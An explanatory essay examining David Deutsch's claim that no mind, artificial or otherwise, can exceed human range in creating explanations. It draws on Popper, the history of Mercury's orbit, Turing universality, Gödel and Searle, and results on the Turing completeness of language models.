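# Universality of computation and whether artificial systems could match or exceed human knowledge creation

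## What does it mean to create knowledge, and what is being claimed?

People create knowledge when they solve a problem with an idea that nobody has had before, such as a theory of why the seasons change or a way to smelt iron. Philosophers have long asked how people do this. The invention of the computer raised two more questions, whether a machine could create knowledge as people do, and whether it could do so in some way that people could never match, however long they worked.

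A universal computer, such as an ordinary laptop, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Universal computers can therefore differ greatly in speed and memory, but not in what they can eventually compute if given enough of both. If the human brain is also a universal computer, then perhaps the same is true of minds, and even the most capable machine possible would surpass a person only in speed and memory.

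The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, builds on that thought to argue that no mind could understand anything that humans are in principle unable to understand. He combines this argument with the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, in which people guess at answers and then look for errors in their guesses. In *David Deutsch* (2023), an interview with the investor Naval, Deutsch called this human way of creating knowledge the ultimate one.

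Philosophers now have real cases to argue over. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions AlphaFold 2, a program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. It also mentions OpenAI's claim in 2026 that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, which was still in dispute when the entry appeared that October. Beisbart discusses such systems mostly as tools for human knowers, but allows that a machine might become a knower in its own right.

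Whether machines can create knowledge depends largely on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge is a kind of belief, as most philosophers have supposed, the answer depends on whether machines believe things. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, avoided the question of belief by separating what a person knows from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, open problems and arguments. A book can hold objective knowledge whether or not anyone reads it. For example, Popper counted each figure in a set of logarithm tables as objective knowledge, even if a computer calculated and printed the tables and nobody ever consulted them.

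By that standard, machines were already producing knowledge in 1968, so the dispute must be about something narrower. For Deutsch, it is about explanations. *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (Deutsch, 2011), defines an explanation as a statement of what is there and how and why it behaves as it does. A table of logarithms does not meet this definition. In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and by that definition he counts no existing program as a thinker.

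### Popper's scheme

Popper compressed his account of how knowledge grows into a line of symbols, which he set out in *A Realist View of Logic, Physics, and History* (1966):

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, which Deutsch describes as a conflict between ideas. In his example, people expected unsupported things to fall and lights to burn out, yet the stars seemed to do neither. Without those expectations, nobody would have found the stars puzzling. Inquiry therefore starts from ideas that people already hold, and observations matter because they clash with those ideas.

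TT is a tentative theory, a guess at a solution. People make such guesses by altering and recombining ideas they already have. On this view, no procedure extracts the theory from the data. Observation is used afterwards to help choose between guesses. Popper and Deutsch disagree on this point with Bayesians, who hold that evidence makes theories more or less probable.

EE is error elimination. The critic uses experiment or argument to look for a contradiction, either between two parts of the theory or between the theory and something else that people have reason to hold. Popper thought this step distinguishes scientists from other animals, because a scientist can discard a false theory, while an animal with a false belief may die of it.

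P2 is the new problem that criticism reveals. Popper proposed measuring progress by the distance between P1 and P2. If P2 turns out to be P1 in another form, the theory has only moved the difficulty, and that may be reason enough to drop it. He also drew a version of the scheme with many tentative theories side by side, each leading to its own new problem, so that researchers can follow whichever looks most promising.

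The scheme describes what happens to a guess but barely explains how anyone comes up with a good one. Deutsch acknowledges in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015) that scientific method assumes that someone has conjectured explanatory theories and does not tell them how to do so. A philosopher of science may accept that gap, but working out how to produce good conjectures is most of the work for anyone who wants to build a machine that creates explanations.

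### Explanations that are hard to vary

Popper is best known for demanding that scientific theories be testable. Deutsch agrees but thinks this demand is far too weak, since even a gambler's belief that he will win tonight is testable. Deutsch's own criterion is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of what it explains.

Deutsch contrasts two explanations of winter. The first is the Greek myth in which a marriage contract forces Persephone to return to the underworld every year, and her mother Demeter's grief makes the earth cold. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia's seasons refute it. But almost any of its details could have been different. Deutsch makes up a version that fits the same observations, in which Persephone has escaped and returns each spring to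 take revenge by cooling the underworld. This pushes its hot air up to the surface and causes summer. If the Greeks had known about Australia, they could have said that Demeter drives warmth away from wherever she is, so it collects in the south. A storyteller can repair the myth in this way after every refutation without getting any closer to the truth.

The real explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere faces the sun more directly for half of the year. Every part of this explanation is needed. Anyone can check, independently of the seasons, that a surface warms more when it faces a source of heat, and that the axis of a spinning ball in space keeps pointing the same way. The tilt also explains the sun's height in the sky at different times of year. It implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and if their seasons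 had coincided, no small change would have saved the theory.

Deutsch later wrote that an explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain, seems to conflict with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. How good an explanation is depends on what else people know at the time, though whether it is true does not, so a good explanation can be false. It also follows, on his account, that an experiment alone cannot refute a theory that has no good rival. A conflicting result only makes the theory problematic, and people may reasonably keep using it until somebody thinks of a better one.

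Deutsch does not offer a measure. He says his argument does not need precise criteria, and clear cases such as Demeter's grief can be judged without them. In closer cases people have to argue about how much a detail matters, and it is not obvious how a programmer would turn that argument into a score.

### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury

Astronomers in the nineteenth century made the same kind of guess twice, and it was right only once.

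The planet Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Either the law was wrong, or the observations were, or something unknown was pulling on the planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and guessed that the cause was an unseen planet. According to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024), he worked out its required mass and position in some 200 pages of calculation. In 1846 Johann Galle searched for it from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. An earlier prediction by the English astronomer John Couch Adams was off by about ten degrees.

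Mercury's orbit was also anomalous. Its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, shifts slowly around the sun, and the pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement but not all of it. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Le Verrier found an excess of 38 arcseconds a century in 1859, and that Simon Newcomb corrected this to 42.95 in 1882. An arcsecond is a 3,600th of a degree, so the discrepancy comes to one degree in roughly 8,400 years.

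Le Verrier again guessed at a planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and it was named Vulcan. The guess was reasonable. As *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) explains, the size of the anomaly would have tied Vulcan's mass to its distance from the sun, so astronomers could not invent any planet they liked. Several observers reported seeing Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings. The reasoning behind Vulcan was no worse than the reasoning behind Neptune, and astronomers had to search the sky to find out which planet existed.

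Others tried to change the law of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance as 1/rⁿ, with n equal to 2. The astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that any slightly larger n would make the perihelion advance, and that n = 2.00000016 would give Mercury's 43 arcseconds. For a nearly circular orbit, the extra advance is about π(n − 2) radians per revolution, and Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century. This is an almost pure example of an easy-to-vary explanation. If the anomaly had been twice as large, an excess of 0.00000032 would have fitted it just as well, and Hall's formula doesn't explain why n should have one value rather than the other.

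General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. In this theory the extra advance per revolution is

6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and elongation of the orbit. Astronomers and physicists had measured all of these for other reasons. The formula gives 43 arcseconds a century and has no number left over to adjust. *Testing gravity with the two-body problem* (2020) adds that the theory did this without conflicting with other observations, whereas the rival repairs all failed somewhere. The same paper presents Einstein as unconcerned with unexplained experimental results, which is a little too neat, since he had tried earlier drafts of the theory on Mercury. But he could not have tuned the final version to fit.

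Popper's scheme fits this history well. The motion of Mercury is P1, the tentative theories are Vulcan, the altered exponent and general relativity, and the decades of searching and calculation were the error elimination. P2 is the deep problem that general relativity and quantum theory contradict each other, so at least one of them must be false. Deutsch's refinement explains the long wait. Between 1859 and 1915, Newton's law had a known discrepancy but no good rival, so it was problematic but not refuted. In another conversation with Naval, Deutsch said that the argument went on until Einstein's theory was the only good explanation left, though infinitely many bad ones remained, as they always do.

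The case supports the hard-to-vary criterion less clearly. Observations ruled out both Vulcan and Hall's exponent, and Popper's demand for tests would have been enough to reject them. The criterion is useful for a different question, how much anyone would have understood if Hall's exponent had survived. They would have known that gravity weakens very slightly faster with distance than Newton thought, but not why.

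### Matching people, outpacing them, outreaching them

When people ask whether machines could be more intelligent than humans, they may have any of three claims in mind. Evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim, which Deutsch accepts, is that machines could match humans. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must be possible, because a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do, and a brain is a physical object. By AGI he means an artificial system that can create explanations as people do. Many others use the term for a system that equals humans at most cognitive tasks, which may be easier to achieve. Showing that AGI is possible in principle does not establish when or how it could be built, and in the same essay Deutsch wrote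 that the field had made no progress whatever in its six decades.

A second claim is that machines could exceed humans in efficiency, meaning the time, memory and data that a mind needs to reach a given piece of knowledge. Deutsch grants that a machine might have better hardware, but he denies that the lead would last, since people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in *David Deutsch*, doubted that anyone could expand a human brain so easily. Efficiency in this sense also depends on more than speed and memory, the two quantities that Deutsch usually mentions. A mind that needed ten guesses where people need a thousand, or one experiment where they need fifty, would be more efficient even on identical hardware.

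The boldest claim is that machines could exceed humans in range, or create knowledge by a better process than conjecture and criticism. Range is everything a mind could come to understand, given unlimited time and memory. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee, but Deutsch rejects this limit on human range.

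The problem of Mercury's orbit illustrates the difference between efficiency and range. Astronomers and physicists needed 56 years to get from Le Verrier's anomaly to Einstein's theory. A machine that did the same in a week would be vastly more efficient, but its theory would still be one that physics students learn. To exceed people in range, it would have to produce an explanation of Mercury's orbit that no person could ever follow, even with unlimited time and paper. A machine with the same range as people could still beat physicists to every discovery by being faster.

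### The argument in numbered steps

In books, essays and interviews, Deutsch has argued against greater range. He told Patel that the argument has two halves, one about hardware and one about software. With its assumptions written out, the argument is as follows.

1. Human brains are universal computers. This needs the physical Church–Turing principle, the claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, and it also needs a brain to be able, with aids such as pencil and paper, to run any program and not only the ones it came with.
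2. Humans are universal explainers, which is Deutsch's term for beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. This needs some link between running any program and understanding any explanation.
3. The world can be explained. This needs a reason to think that no part of reality is closed to explanation, or open only to minds of some other kind.
4. So no mind, artificial or extraterrestrial, has a greater range than humans have.

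If humans can understand every explanation that any mind could understand, the conclusion follows from that alone, almost by definition. The other two premises mainly support this one, as Deutsch's reply to Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity* shows. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the reply at length. If the supposed barrier to human understanding is a shortage of speed or memory, Deutsch argues, people can overcome it with computers, because brains and computers are already universal. If the barrier is one of quality that no added hardware could overcome, then Rees is in effect saying that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch puts on a level with belief in Persephone.

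The four steps don't mention conjecture and criticism. Two minds could have the same range but reach it by different methods, much as two different programs can compute the same function, so equal range would not show that there is only one way to create knowledge. Deutsch relies on Popper for the claim that there is only one way. He says Popper's argument implies that everything that thinks must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. He told Naval that assuming there is a more powerful way is equivalent to invoking the supernatural.

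## What does the universality of computation show about minds?

The first step in Deutsch's argument is that human brains are universal computers. This means both that a computer could do whatever a brain does and that a person with enough paper could run any program a computer can. Both ideas go back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who described a universal machine before anyone had built an electronic computer.

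### One machine that imitates the others

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to define precisely what a person does when calculating by rote. He imagined a machine that scans a paper tape one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

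Turing's first example prints 010101… for ever. He left a blank square after each digit, but without those gaps two rules are enough. Call the states p and q:

- In state p, on a blank square: print 0, move right, go into state q.
- In state q, on a blank square: print 1, move right, go into state p.

The rules are strings of symbols, so they can go on a tape too. In Turing's code, D followed by one A stands for the first state, and D followed by two stands for the second. D alone is a blank, DC is the symbol 0, DCC is the symbol 1, and R means "move right". The first rule becomes DADDCRDAA and the second DAADDCCRDA. Turing then replaced each letter with a digit and ended each rule with a 7, which turns this machine into the number 313325311731133225317.

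The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. Further along, it keeps a record of what the imitated machine's tape would look like, with the current state written just to the left of the scanned square. It finds the state and symbol in the latest record, searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair, and copies out the record with the rule's change made. Then it starts again. For the two-rule machine the first three rounds go like this, with □ for a blank square:

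| Latest record | Matching rule | Next record |
|---|---|---|
| p□ | state p, blank | 0q□ |
| 0q□ | state q, blank | 01p□ |
| 01p□ | state p, blank | 010q□ |

The universal machine only matches and copies, and its own rules never change. It imitates a different machine when someone writes a different description on its tape. Princeton University's *5.3 Universality* explains that modern processors do much the same, keeping programs and data in one memory where the same contents can serve as either. Any two universal computers can therefore eventually compute the same things, since each can run a description of the other.

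### What no program can do

There are problems that none of these machines can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

Suppose a program, HALT, could always tell correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. It could then be used to write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program and uses HALT to check whether that program stops when given its own text. CONTRARY runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When CONTRARY is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what HALT predicts, so HALT is wrong and no such program can exist. Turing's own proof concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine will go on printing digits without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) credits the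 halting problem to the logician Martin Davis, in the early 1950s.

The halting problem bears on real mathematical questions. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for a counterexample will halt only if the conjecture is false, so HALT would have settled this conjecture, and many others, without any mathematical insight. People often work out whether a particular program halts, but if their brains are computers, they have no method that works for every program. A faster machine wouldn't have one either.

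### From rote calculation to physics

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The Church–Turing thesis, as logicians use the term, is named after Turing and Alonzo Church and concerns the work of such people: a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a method as effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment but paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Because the thesis covers only methods that need no ingenuity, it can't settle whether ingenuity is itself a kind of computation.

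Logicians trust the thesis partly because every attempt to define rote calculation precisely has picked out the same set of functions. These definitions all describe human calculation. The encyclopedia therefore calls it a fallacy to treat their agreement as evidence that no machine of any kind could compute other functions, as some writers have done.

Logic alone doesn't rule out machines more powerful than an ordinary Turing machine. An accelerating Turing machine would complete each step in half the time of the one before, so it would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. It could solve the halting problem by writing 0 on an answer square, running the program in question, and changing the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. If nobody can build such a machine, the reason must lie in physics.

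Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, therefore restated the idea as a principle of physics, that a universal machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He defined a machine as operating by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it moves, the motion depends only on a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the motion. He considered a simulation perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the system it simulates, even statistically.

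In classical physics, Turing's machine fails this test. A pendulum can hang at any of a continuum of angles, but there are only as many finite tapes as whole numbers, so most of the pendulum's states have no tape to represent them. In response, Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it passes.

He first showed that a short list of operations on single quantum bits, combined with ordinary computing steps, can approximate any change that quantum theory allows in a finite set of bits, as closely as anyone likes. To get from an approximation to an exact match, he used the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. A real system is therefore never perfectly isolated from its surroundings, and its behaviour is always slightly noisy. Deutsch argued that any such behaviour is exactly a random mixture of behaviours that the computer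 can already produce, much as a point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. A perfectly isolated system would lie on the edge of the space of possible behaviours, where this argument fails, and the computer could only approximate it.

Deutsch proved that if quantum theory and the third law of thermodynamics are true, a quantum computer with unlimited memory can perfectly simulate any system whose state space has finitely many dimensions. He left open whether every finite system in nature is like that, but he had some evidence that it is. If the thermodynamics of black holes is right, a region with surface area A has a finite number of distinguishable states, at most exp(Ac³/4ħG). For a ball 20 centimetres across, large enough to hold a brain, that limit is a number with about 5 × 10⁶⁷ digits.

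Deutsch compared the status of his principle to that of the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute it directly, because nobody could test the infinitely many programs that might simulate an apparent counterexample. Physicists would have to give it up if they accepted a well-tested theory that contradicted it. They mostly haven't so far, and *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) treats the physical principle as a common supposition among them. In the encyclopedia's weaker version, a Turing machine need only be able to simulate each finite system to any chosen accuracy. The encyclopedia describes even this as an open question.

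### From physics to brains

A brain is a finite physical object, and nobody has found anything in it that breaks the known laws of physics. If the principle holds, some program would make a computer respond as a given brain would, including writing down a new theory whenever the brain would.

The simulation wouldn't have to be perfect. Heat constantly jostles the molecules of a living brain, yet people still think well enough. A simulation whose errors were smaller than that jostling would differ from the brain about as much as the brain differs from itself from one occasion to the next. It might not predict what a particular person will think of next, but it would think of things that the person could have thought of. This also mostly answers the worry about continuous quantities, since the noise would have scrambled the digits that a computer drops.

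The converse claim, that a person can run any program, needs no deep physics. Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine", since he can follow any table of rules by hand. Deutsch told Patel something similar about brains, though he added that he didn't literally mean any program. People die, and some problems would take longer than the age of the universe, but those are limits of speed and memory.

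The argument establishes that a program for an artificial mind exists, but it doesn't provide any part of that program. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch guessed that the crucial part can't be very long, because humans have the ability and apes don't, so the difference must be encoded in the small amount of DNA that separates humans from chimpanzees. That may be too hopeful. Those stretches of DNA act on a brain that the rest of the genome has already specified, so the genetic difference could be small even if the program as a whole is very long.

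The argument also doesn't show that running the program would be practical. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a computer that looks for a proof of n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ strings. It would eventually find any such proof that exists, but at n = 1,000 the universe would run down before the search finished. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so what it does can be done with little energy, though not necessarily on a digital computer.

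It also doesn't follow that present AI systems have the right program. They run on universal computers, but so do spreadsheets.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians can do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any consistent system F of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic and whose theorems a computer could list. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. They then suppose that F captures everything a mathematician could ever prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but F can't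 prove G. They conclude that neither F nor any other such system captures everything the mathematician could prove.

Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the mathematician has proved only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, where F is now a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. It is hard to see how anyone could know that. Gottlob Frege, for example, was confident in the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they led to a contradiction.

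Penrose replied that his argument concerned what mathematicians believe after correcting their mistakes. In 1994 he added a new argument, which assumes that mathematicians know their own methods are sound. David Chalmers answered the following year that this assumption by itself leads to a contradiction for any mind, computational or not. If Chalmers is right, Penrose's argument gives a reason to reject the assumption but does not show that minds can do anything computers can't.

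Anyone who accepts Popper's account has a further reason to doubt the argument from Gödel's theorem. If mathematicians guess at axioms and drop the ones that fail, then their assertions over the years, taken together, don't form a consistent system, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. A program could guess and revise in the same way. Turing made nearly the same point in a 1947 lecture, saying that the theorems restrict machines that never make mistakes and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

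### The Chinese room

John Searle, another philosopher, accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would understand anything. In 1992 he called it demonstrably true that such a simulation is possible, citing "Church's thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the actual thesis concerns rote calculation and does not support his claim.

In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes and copies out other shapes as instructed, and the people outside think a fluent speaker wrote the answers. The man is running a program but understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

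The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. If anything in the room understands it, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Critics reply that his head might then be running two programs, only one of which can speak to us in English. The thought experiment also owes some of its force to leaving out how long the work would take. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, relay a complaint by the logician Alasdair Urquhart that Searle ignores efficiency. A man working by hand might need many lifetimes to produce one sentence, and our intuitions about so strange a system may be unreliable.

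Searle also held that the mind as a computer program is only the latest in a line of metaphors, after the steam engine and the telegraph. Deutsch answers in the Oxford Martin School essay that this one is not a metaphor, because universality follows from the known laws of physics. That is a good reply to the charge of metaphor, but it doesn't answer the Chinese room argument. Searle can accept the physics and still question whether a simulated mind understands, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

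A simulated calculation, on the other hand, is a calculation. If the room produced a new and correct theory of Mercury's orbit, astronomers could read it, test it and teach it. It would be new knowledge in Popper's objective sense, even if the man inside didn't understand it. So the Chinese room bears on whether a machine would know what it had produced, but leaves open whether it could create knowledge.

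Searle's Chinese room raises a problem for Deutsch, though Searle didn't intend it to. If a person can run a program without understanding what it does, as the man in the room does, then people's ability to run every program doesn't by itself mean that they can understand every explanation.

### Physics beyond Turing machines

An ordinary computer might be unable to do what brains do if brains relied on a physical process that no Turing machine could simulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more than a dozen proposals for such processes. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in 1981 that a system governed by the three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. István Németi and his colleagues designed a computer that uses gravity's slowing of time to solve the halting problem. Toby Cubitt's group proved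 that no program can determine, for every quantum material of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its two lowest energy levels.

None of these examples closely resembles a brain. Nobody knows whether Pour-El and Richards's starting conditions can occur in nature, and Németi's machine needs a black hole. Cubitt has described his models as somewhat artificial, and the theorem is about idealised materials of unlimited size.

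Penrose proposed that quantum states in the brain's microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, collapse in a way that no computer can reproduce, under laws that physicists have yet to discover. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would decay within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too quickly to affect nerve signals, which take around a thousandth of a second. Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff disputes the figures. But ordinary quantum effects wouldn't be enough for Penrose, because Deutsch's universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine. His proposal therefore depends on the undiscovered laws, and his main stated reason for expecting them was the argument from Gödel.

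In his 1985 paper, Deutsch allows that physics could have turned out this way, and explains how to test a device that supposedly detects which programs halt. If the device classified a program as never halting, but an ordinary computer ran the program and it halted, the theory behind the device would be false.

If such a process did exist, engineers might learn to build it into a machine, so artificial minds would still be possible, though not on ordinary computers. The process would be a greater threat to the claim that nothing can exceed human range. If it could occur in machines but not in brains, a machine could settle questions that no person could settle, even with unlimited paper. People would have to accept its answers on trust or on the strength of the physics behind the machine.

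### Language models as universal machines

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which produce each word or piece of a word by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. This limits the computation per word, so a transformer that had to answer immediately, without writing intermediate steps, would be weaker than a Turing machine. But a language model can take the text it has already written as input, so that text can serve as a Turing machine's tape.

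Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that a transformer used in this way can imitate any Turing machine. They chose the network's weights by hand and let it store numbers with unlimited precision, which no real chip can do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, needed precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. They also showed that a transformer allowed to write only a few intermediate steps can solve far fewer problems than one allowed to write many.

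Those proofs are about networks that could be built. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini studied an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They reduced a universal Turing machine to 2,027 simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and found a single prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly. The model reads a small window of a long text and adds its output to the end of the text, then the window moves forward. If the model always chose the most likely continuation, it would in principle run any program.

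In practice the model would need text of unlimited length and would have to run for millions of steps without an error. Even if we grant those idealisations, the result shows only that the model can follow a program supplied from outside, as Turing's clerk did. The proofs don't address whether a language model left to itself would write a program worth running.

### Why universality is cheap

Some very simple systems are universal. One is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update together at each step. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. It becomes white if all three are black, if all three are white, or if only the left one is black, and otherwise it becomes black. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that this system, known as Rule 110, can run any program given a suitable starting row. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick showed in 2019 that the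 card game Magic: The Gathering is also universal.

Stephen Wolfram, who had conjectured that Rule 110 was universal, thinks no system can have more computing power than a universal machine. This is part of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, as stated on Wolfram Science. If he is right, a brain and a row of coloured cells running Rule 110 can compute the same things. Yet no row of cells has discovered anything except what a programmer could have set it up to work out.

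A universal system can imitate anything computable, so we learn very little about what a system will do from knowing that it is universal. *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics* makes this point about its own candidate theories of the universe. Because the models are universal, they can reproduce any universe that a Turing machine could, so the important issue is whether one of them does so faithfully and efficiently. By Deutsch's own standard, "the brain is a universal computer" would be a poor explanation of human creativity, because it would be just as true of a brain that never had an idea.

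Deutsch seems to accept this. He told Patel that intricate enough changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a human mind, because an ape's brain has less memory than a person's but enough. On his view, apes have adequate hardware but have never explained anything, so the program people run must be what sets people apart. To show that people can understand whatever can be understood, he must therefore argue from the nature of that program, which nobody yet knows how to write.

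## Can humans understand everything that can be understood?

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people, unlike apes, run a program that can eventually reach any explanation there is. He is mostly responding to Rees's comparison of humans to chimpanzees.

### Rees and the chimpanzee

Deutsch replies that if the only limits are speed and memory, people were overcoming them long before they had computers, by using pencil and paper to work out what they couldn't hold in their heads. He quotes a remark attributed to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, suggested that a superintelligent alien might have no more success explaining its ideas to us than a physicist would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that if the alien's idea took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, people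 could in principle add memory to their brains.

If extra hardware could not overcome a supposed limit on human understanding, Deutsch regards the claim that the limit exists as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the Persephone myth. He argues that the boundary is easy to vary. Someone in 1600 could have placed it just past the motions of the planets, and Rees has no better reason for placing it somewhere past quantum theory. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Without that explanation, he said, he might as well claim that a humanoid robot with a few minutes of prepared lines had just taken Patel's place.

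Mathematicians can explain one kind of limit, since they have proved that some propositions are undecidable. Deutsch doesn't think this limits understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would write it into their equations as f(x) and study its properties, even though they couldn't always predict what would happen. In *Explanations That Reach the Entire Universe*, a 2021 conversation with Naval, the science writer Brett Hall adds that understanding everything requires understanding the theories that explain the facts, not knowing every fact.

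The charge of supernaturalism works against the view that there are parts of the world that no mind could ever explain. Rees suggested something weaker, that other minds could explain them but ours couldn't. Those minds would obey the laws of physics, as ours do. Humans can already explain things that chimpanzees can't, and nothing about those things is supernatural. So Deutsch needs a reason to think that no other mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpass chimpanzees'. His reason is that chimpanzees don't explain anything at all, whereas humans have made what he calls the jump to universality.

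### The jump to universality

Deutsch describes how a modest reform can take a system from a limited range to an unlimited one, as happened with number systems. A shepherd who cuts one notch per sheep needs a million notches for a million sheep. Roman numerals are shorter, but if M is the largest symbol, a million takes a thousand Ms, and writing much larger numbers requires new symbols. The Indian system, which we still use, can represent every whole number with ten digits because their values depend on their position. Deutsch finds the same pattern in alphabets, movable type, computers and the genetic code, which evolved in single-celled organisms and is now also used by animals as complex as elephants.

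Deutsch thinks that minds went through a similar change, in which our ancestors' brains got gradually better at some more limited task until one further improvement let them explain anything. He acknowledges that this is conjecture. He also calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there might be levels of universality in between, but "tentatively" assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

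His best evidence is that people can make things evolution can't. He pointed out to Naval that no other species has ever made a campfire, though many would have benefited. Bombardier beetles could evolve in stages to squirt boiling water at their enemies, because squirting cold water is some use and warm water a bit more, but half a campfire is no use. Natural selection can only produce what it can reach through a series of viable organisms, while a person can imagine the finished fire and work through any number of useless stages to make it.

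This difference shows that people can cross gaps that stop natural selection, but not that they can cross every gap. Each of Deutsch's examples is universal only for a particular domain. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but no finite string of them gives the square root of 2 exactly, and someone who knew only whole numbers would have thought the system complete. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had first defined the class of machines it had to imitate. Nobody has defined the class of all explanations, so we can't check whether human minds can understand all of them.

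### Running a program and finding one

In the version he gave Patel, Deutsch discusses hardware first, then software, where he asks whether there are concepts that humans are inherently unable to grasp. He supposes that mathematical insight, or love, needs a specialised part of the brain that some people lack. That part would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it and give those people the missing ability.

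That is a good argument, but it is about hardware again. It shows that a person could acquire any ability that someone knows how to build into a device. Whether the program people already run would ever lead them to the device, or to the idea, is a separate matter. The two kinds of universality have a different logical form:

- **Universal computer:** for every program, there is an input that makes the machine run it.
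- **Universal explainer:** there is one program, the one people run, that can reach every explanation.

A laptop is a universal computer, but if it is running a chess program, it only plays chess until somebody gives it another program. Nobody can give people the next theory of physics, so they have to find it themselves, and a brain that could run the right program may not have a method for finding that program. People can rewrite their own ways of thinking, unlike chess programs, as Deutsch could reply, but a program that rewrites itself is still a program, and there may be versions of itself that it would never reach.

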